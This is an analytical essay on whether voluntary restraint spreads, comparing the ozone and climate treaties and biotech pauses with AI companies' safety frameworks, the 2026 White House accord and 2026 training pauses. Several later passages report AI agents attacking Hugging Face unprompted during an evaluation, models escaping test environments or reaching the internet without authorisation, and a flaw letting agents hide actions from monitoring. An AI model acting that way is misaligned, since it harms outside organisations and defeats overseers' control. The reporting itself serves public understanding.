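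The treaty also had problems. Because the fund would pay to close factories later, developing countries had little reason not to build more of them in the meantime. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, which also destroy ozone, while it was building others. Smuggling grew too, and industry estimates suggested that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use came from the black market. From about 2012, factories in eastern China secretly made CFC-11 again. Scientists noticed the gas in the atmosphere only in 2018, even though anyone with the right instruments can measure it from another continent. Emissions fell quickly after that.

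Even so, the table shows a 96 percent fall in reported sales between 1987 and 2000. Companies in some countries that were still producing did not report, so the true fall was smaller. It was still far larger than anything the spray bans achieved, and the developing countries later completed their own phase-out. Hoffman and colleagues' review suggests that few environmental treaties have done as well.

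### DuPont's change of position

DeSombre rejects the common explanation that this success came easily because substitutes were already available and the treaty demanded little. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, stopped looking for new substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Even in March 1988, alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

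Maxwell and Briscoe give a slightly different but compatible account, in which DuPont's chemists had identified candidate substitutes by the late 1970s but found them too toxic or too expensive. Substitutes were technically plausible, but nobody wanted to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in chemicals that would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs while customers could still buy CFCs. A binding rule was likely to create a market for the substitutes, so the treaty helped produce the chemicals that made compliance cheap.

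In 1975, DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The company itself decided whether the research was good enough. According to Smith (1998), it led the industry's opposition to further controls for the next 11 years. *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". A conditional promise is weak when the company that makes it also judges whether the condition has been met, and several AI companies have made such promises.

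DuPont came out in favour of international limits in September 1986. Its managers had studied the science again after the discovery of the ozone hole, and they expected strict American regulation whatever they did. A treaty would impose similar costs on their European competitors and create customers abroad for the substitutes. Those competitors wondered whether DuPont was hiding a technical breakthrough.

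In the ozone case, the most useful effect of acting first was that companies facing limits at home lobbied for a treaty, because they wanted everyone else to face the same limits. Those limits came from American law, not voluntary restraint. An American law on large training runs could give AI companies a similar but weaker motive, since a developer has nothing more profitable to sell in place of a frontier model.

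DuPont did eventually act alone. On 4 March 1988 its chairman was still defending production. Within three weeks the company announced a complete phase-out, after an international panel found that ozone had fallen by as much as 3 percent over some populated areas of the United States and Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The announcement encouraged governments to aim for a full phase-out in 1990. But the treaty already existed when DuPont made its announcement, and a DuPont vice-president had argued that other producers would get the credit if the company waited. An executive at ICI, a British rival, was unimpressed and said it had long been clear that these CFCs would disappear.

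### Climate targets, binding and voluntary

Governments first tried a binding treaty on climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

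Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but missed its target by a wide margin. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and faced no penalty. Under the rules, a country that fell short had to make up the difference, plus 30 percent, in the next period, but no country had to take on a target for that period. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol and declined a second target.

The countries that remained bound for the whole first period met their targets, at least on paper, some by buying credits from abroad. Russia and much of eastern Europe had met theirs before the protocol was signed, because their heavy industry had collapsed. Kyoto thus had high compliance but low participation, and it required little of many members beyond what they would have done anyway. Global emissions kept rising. Barrett's model predicts much the same outcome for a treaty that countries can leave without penalty.

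The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that countries choose themselves. Each country must submit a pledge every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to achieve the pledge. Governments review their collective progress every five years, next in 2028. In effect, the agreement relies on countries to lead one another by example and makes their examples public.

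Participation in the Paris Agreement has been much better than under Kyoto, though the United States has now left twice. But the pledged emissions cuts are far too small to meet the 1.5°C goal. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the UN Environment Programme's summary of its October findings. To return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. The new pledges, from about two thirds of all countries, would cut them by 11 to 15 percent if governments carried them out in full. The gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than a quarter of what the world emitted in 2025.

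Governments are not on course to keep even these pledges. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.6°C if countries fulfilled their pledges and then made similar efforts, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The gap between policies and pledges appeared to narrow in 2026, but mostly because the UN stopped counting the American pledge after the United States withdrew. A voluntary AI pledge could likewise look more successful if its worst performer left and observers judged it only by the remaining members.

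Countries were also slow to submit targets, the one thing that Paris does require. Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable* reports that only 60 of 193 members had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline. The others faced no consequences for missing it.

However, the world was heading for around 4°C of warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Dawn. The UN Environment Programme sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and says that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, because many countries would have built cheap solar power without it.

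### Europe as a leader

The European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990 while its economy has grown, which shows that a rich region can do both. It is harder to establish whether this persuaded anyone else. In 2007 European leaders promised to cut emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. They never did, and the EU kept the lower target. The conditional offer gave little incentive to countries that did not already want a strong agreement.

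Europe had much more influence through prices. From 2000 Germany guaranteed generous payments for solar power, which created a large market for panels. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it, and panel prices fell by around 90 percent during the 2010s. Countries with no interest in following Germany's example now install panels because they are cheap. Safety methods that an AI developer gave away could spread in the same way if they were cheap enough for careless rivals to adopt.

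In 2026 the EU began backing its example with a border carbon charge. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods must pay for the emissions involved in making them, at roughly the price European producers pay. Suppose the European price is €70 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and a foreign mill emits two tonnes for each tonne of steel. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €140 per tonne of steel. If the mill already pays its own government €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, that government collects €60 and the importer owes only €80. Exporting countries therefore have a reason to set their own carbon price even if they aren't concerned about the climate.

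Some governments have responded to the EU's border charge. Turkey, which sells a large share of its exports to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up carbon trading, and Britain decided to introduce its own border charge. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in the same year, though it had planned to do so anyway. Russia challenged the EU's charge at the World Trade Organization. It is too soon to tell whether the new laws will reduce emissions. Turkey had the second-largest increase in emissions of any country in 2025, after the United States, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

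The charge also has limited reach. A steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. An AI rule that depended on access to the European market would similarly do little to constrain a developer that sold its models only at home, even though those models could still do damage in Europe.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would make bacteria produce new toxins or resist antibiotics, and the other would insert genes from animal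 viruses into them.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers and journalists watching. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep avoiding the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned similar precautions into rules, and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

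The pause on recombinant DNA experiments is the best case for voluntary restraint among researchers. Berg's group created a norm within months, and the binding rules came nearly two years later. But the circumstances were favourable. Few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, and the pause lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of the research these scientists could do. They also needed to publish to get credit for a discovery, which would have revealed any breach. A breach would have offended colleagues who sat on the committees that awarded grants.

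In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients, in Italy and Israel, without his university's approval. The NIH withdrew some of his federal grants, and he resigned as head of his department. A private company using its own money would have had less to fear from the NIH.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to hold back but that commercial rivals rarely do. The early biotechnology industry only partly supports this. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, yet most said they would follow the rules voluntarily, partly to keep Congress from passing a law. Companies also looked for faster routes that the rules left open. In 1978 scientists working with Genentech, a new company in California, beat two university teams to making human insulin in bacteria. They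 built the gene chemically, which avoided the strict containment required for natural human DNA. This broke no rule and was arguably safer. But a company that wants to win will study the exact wording of a pause, and AI developers could look for faster routes that a limit on training computation leaves open.

### The gene-edited children of 2018

By 2015 biologists could make changes to a human embryo's genes that the resulting child would pass on to later generations. The organisers of an international summit that year said it would be irresponsible to create a child from an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade researchers to implant embryos they had experimented on, but set no clear penalty.

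In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Several American scientists had known of or suspected his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none made the plans public. Almost everyone in the field accepted and followed the norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but this did not prevent the births because one scientist was enough to break it.

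The safeguards that had worked in 1974 did not stop him. Chinese investigators reported that he had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision, so no funder could cut him off. He had business interests in genetics, and the investigators thought he wanted fame as well as profit. He kept the work secret until the children existed, so exposure came too late to prevent it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

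The penalty may deter others in China, but laws and incentives differ in other countries. A 1997 European convention bans heritable changes to human genes, but neither China nor the United States belongs to it. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. It says it will not start a pregnancy unless its research shows the technique is safe. Like DuPont in 1975, it would have a stake in what the research finds.

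An AI company's position is closer to Preventive's than to Berg's. Its money comes from investors and customers, who may leave if it falls behind. It can also profit from a training run without publishing anything, whereas a biologist in 1974 had little use for a secret result. To have the kind of influence the NIH had, a government would need to control something else that developers cannot do without, such as advanced chips, electricity or large public contracts.

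## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of model capability. As GovAI explains, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had introduced the idea of such policies earlier that year. By about December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published one.

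### Copying or government pressure

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic's claim that its policy encouraged both is plausible, but governments were also pressing companies on safety. The White House had obtained safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. Google DeepMind's framework came out days before the next summit, in Seoul.

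At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company promised to decide what level of risk was intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in February 2025, so the deadline probably influenced them more than the example Anthropic had set 17 months earlier.

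But the deadline carried no penalty, and by about the end of 2025 only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

The Chinese companies had not caught up by the following summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, or at the French company Mistral. The index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership. Amodei expects safe practices to spread as companies compete for recruits, but an American company's reputation probably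 puts little pressure on a developer in Hangzhou that hires mostly in China.

The contents of the frameworks also suggest that companies have copied the idea of a framework much more readily than the strongest practices in it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies and calculates that one adopting every leading practice already in use at its peers would reach 54 percent, three times the median score of about 18 percent.

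### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen companies made commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House created no way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

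*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the indicators for protecting model weights cover cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

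The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits its other figures. Eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the other two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.) The low score is worrying because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

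A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight required public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that produced neither got the points automatically.

The scores don't measure how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour either, because Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better, which is the selection problem again. They recommend that companies making future commitments report whether those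 commitments changed what they do.

### Late reports and low grades

Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the first release experimental, and published a safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report the following month.

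Google and OpenAI could defend themselves because the promises were loosely worded. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. The commitments covered GPT-4.1 if "current" meant July 2023 but not if it meant the day of the model's release, and nobody had the authority to decide which reading was right.

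For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

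These grades reflect what the panel considers adequate, not whether companies kept their promises. The institute is also an advocacy group that has campaigned against the race to superintelligence, and its reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The ranking is more informative than the grades. It largely matches the ranking by Wang and colleagues, with a few leading developers doing noticeably better than the rest.

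It is harder to tell whether companies are becoming more open over time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the researchers had added new criteria and new companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, so some of the fall may reflect these changes. IBM scored highest, with 95, although it had published no framework for severe risks, so a developer's openness about a model is a poor guide to how much restraint it would show.

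### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety frameworks so that how much they would give up depends partly on their competitors.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. When it announced the new version of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

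The requirement to have stronger safeguards than a careless rival would still let OpenAI weaken its own considerably. Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the requirement. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would judge whether that condition was met, much as DuPont judged the evidence on CFCs.

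In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the company's earlier promise to pause with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic warns that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic commits to and what it recommends for the industry is small for today's risks and grows with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons. For models that could help experts create something far worse than Covid-19, it recommends that developers show that even well-resourced groups are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the weights. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing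 protections to more uses, study the most worrying scenarios and advise policymakers.

For models that could do the work of entire top research teams, Anthropic recommends protection against users and thieves backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and publish its findings, with an outside reviewer. These are real commitments, but Anthropic could meet them all and still keep training a model it could not fully protect.

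OpenAI's clause allows it to loosen a strict rule if a rival is careless, while Anthropic, under the conditional promise described earlier, would follow a stricter plan than its default if all its rivals were careful. The results could be similar, because if three competitors are careful and one is not, OpenAI may relax its rule and Anthropic need not delay. In both cases, the least careful developer can determine how much restraint there is.

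### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic cited competition as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

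The old policy had practical problems too. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

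Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. That would have been the kind of easy promise that Downs and colleagues describe in arms control. Admitting that the promise no longer held was more honest than making it meaningless. But Anthropic still retreated from its commitment, and did so before the situation it feared had arisen.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its own. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is harsher than Anthropic's text supports, because the company still promises to explain in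 its risk reports why a model's benefits justify its risks, though it makes that judgement itself.

All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, including the promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. Weaker promises in their own policies are hard to reconcile with that one, but no institution exists to rule on the conflict. A company can also change its policy at any time. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint cannot count on the same policy being in force six months later.

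These changes also suggest that imitation can lower standards. OpenAI's clause came ten months before Anthropic's new policy. Nobody has shown that one company copied the other, and the competitive pressure that all the companies face could also explain both changes. Still, a company can more easily drop a promise to pause once a competitor has made its own promise conditional.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

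On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page document that the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence, using its preferred term for AI. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia.

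Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

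The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it neither appoints a common one nor specifies how to test a model.

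The White House added deadlines on 3 December, after officials met the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, which the 2023 commitments did not.

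The accord has strong participation within the United States, including Meta and xAI as well as the companies that usually do best in safety rankings, but no Chinese developer has joined. Its depth is more doubtful because it sets no limit on the size or timing of a training run and no level of risk at which a company must stop. A company whose auditor found a serious fault would have to fix it, but could choose to keep training in the meantime.

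The accord uses outside auditors, which makes it more like the later version of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme than the original. But it has no penalty equivalent to expulsion. Nobody can judge compliance until the first deadlines pass.

Amodei notes that the accord recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised 17 days earlier. That promise may have shaped the accord. However, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems or beyond their test environments, and the accord specifically covers such break-ins, so the companies and the White House had a strong reason to act even without Anthropic's example.

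### Which practices spread

Wang and colleagues' individual indicators show how adoption fell as commitments became more demanding.

| Indicator | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
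| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which also helps to advertise the model. All had joined a government consortium on AI safety, which counted as belonging to a forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let government testers examine their models directly. Secrecy may explain the figure for insider threats, but it can't easily explain why so few companies had such agreements, since the two that did were willing to disclose them.

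The Future of Life Institute's grades follow the same pattern. The highest grades were a B+ for sharing information and a B- for safety frameworks. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans to keep control of extremely capable AI.

Testing for dangerous capabilities has spread among the leading developers. Mowshowitz writes that the major companies all test their models before release and that it would be insane not to. He also values Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies. But he points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy California's law. Anthropic says it did this to keep its own policy focused on the worst risks. A less scrupulous company could use the same arrangement to show regulators one document and follow another.

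Some safeguards on what models do have also spread. To meet its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These programs screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic switched on the full set of protections in May 2025 and says that other companies have since adopted similar classifiers. This is the best evidence in these frameworks for the race to the top, because the policy changed how products worked. It probably helped that Anthropic had found the cost reasonable.

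Companies have less reliably kept commitments that would shut them out of a market or let competitors overtake them. Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, according to the index, and they weakened their promises to pause over much the same period. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. However, written promises do not perfectly predict behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most capable models in the autumn of 2026, after weakening their promises to do so.

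## The slowdowns of 2026 and how rivals responded

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back training or a finished model without a regulator ordering them to. Their decisions are the closest thing so far to a test of leadership by example among the leading AI developers. But it was not a controlled test, because the companies chose when to slow down, often had several reasons for doing so, and decided what to disclose.

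Most of the restraint came after a July attack on Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation without being asked to, and METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI then reviewed what its agents had done elsewhere, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

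### What the companies held back

The companies both delayed releases and paused training in 2026. Delaying a release may protect the public from misuse without slowing frontier development much, because the company can still use the finished model to build the next one. Pausing training affects progress more directly.

Anthropic's slowdown began before the July attack. It withheld Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public, from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei estimated that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

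In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. The two-week pause covered training aimed at deployment, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that its new flagship model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, with stronger safeguards.

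At the end of August, Anthropic announced in a post called "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

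On 30 November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities, and introduced a 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can help build a successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model, and that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work once it has judged it safe for internal use. Anthropic is also keeping some newer models from general release until it has better classifiers to detect misuse.

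| When in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason | What outsiders could confirm | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | Danger to the public | The model was not on general sale | Closed part of the gap, by Amodei's estimate |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Stronger safeguards | Nothing | Anthropic paused some training for its own reasons |
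| August | Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Better alignment and security | Nothing | No known response |
| By mid-September | Meta: a Muse model | Not stated | Safety and security | The model was not on sale | No known response |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access | Nothing | Anthropic and Google launched models |
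| Late September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | Did not stay within its authorisation well enough | The model never went on sale | Anthropic and Google launched models |
| November–January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security of its weights, and alignment | A statement to investors | OpenAI and Google launched models |
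| From 30 November | Anthropic: use of new frontier models to improve their successors | 14 days per model | Time to study each model | Nothing | No known response by early December |
| From 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Until its classifiers improve | Misuse | The models are not on general sale | No known response by early December |

Outsiders can see that a model is not on sale, but they cannot see whether it was ready for release. They had to rely almost entirely on what the companies told them about the pauses in training.

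### The end of OpenAI's September pause

In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it restarted on 1 October.

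But OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October. A rival that meant to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and waited for it to announce the restart, would have paused for 33 days instead of 11. The extra three weeks would have set that rival back more than the whole pause set back OpenAI. A rival that expected this would have had good reason not to follow at all.

Outsiders could not easily judge the results of the work either. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

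### What rivals released in the meantime

Competition continued during the 11-day pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon as the pause ended and had replaced that model by mid-November. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted it as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost.

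OpenAI had also returned to the market by then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as a frontier model for customers' hardest projects. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz examined in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released outside the company at its High level for AI self-improvement.

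Chinese developers also kept releasing models. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi had introduced MiMo-V2.6, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. By late October Moonshot was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. xAI had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, six days before OpenAI announced its first pause, so the release can't have been a response to the announcement.

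These launches do not show that rivals sped up to take advantage of the pauses, because a model that goes on sale two days after a rival stops training must have been in training long before. The dates on which each company started its next large training run would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them. The pauses did not, however, persuade rivals to hold back models they had already built.

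### What rivals copied

Rivals were quicker to match access for outside evaluators than any other measure. On 12 September Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators. Within days, AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported that Altman had called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), OpenAI was allowing some form of embedded evaluation by early December.

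This is a clear case of one company setting an example and its closest rival following within days, though both have done less than they promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but writes that neither company gives them everything an employee can see, because both have intellectual property to protect. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, had warned in September that such audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies made firm and public commitments.

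Developers can let evaluators in without delaying a model. No company is known to have matched a rival's delay, and by early December 2026 none appeared to have said publicly that it had postponed training because another had.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in August, but they were probably responding to similar accidents rather than to each other. Each had recently found that its own models had got into other organisations' systems. Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together.

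Anthropic's pretraining delay is the hardest decision to classify. Anthropic had decided on it by 26 October, a few weeks after OpenAI's September pause, so OpenAI could have influenced it. But *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and attributed it to the safety standard Anthropic wanted to meet. OpenAI's pause may have made the delay easier by slightly reducing the risk of falling behind, though nobody at Anthropic seems to have given that as a reason.

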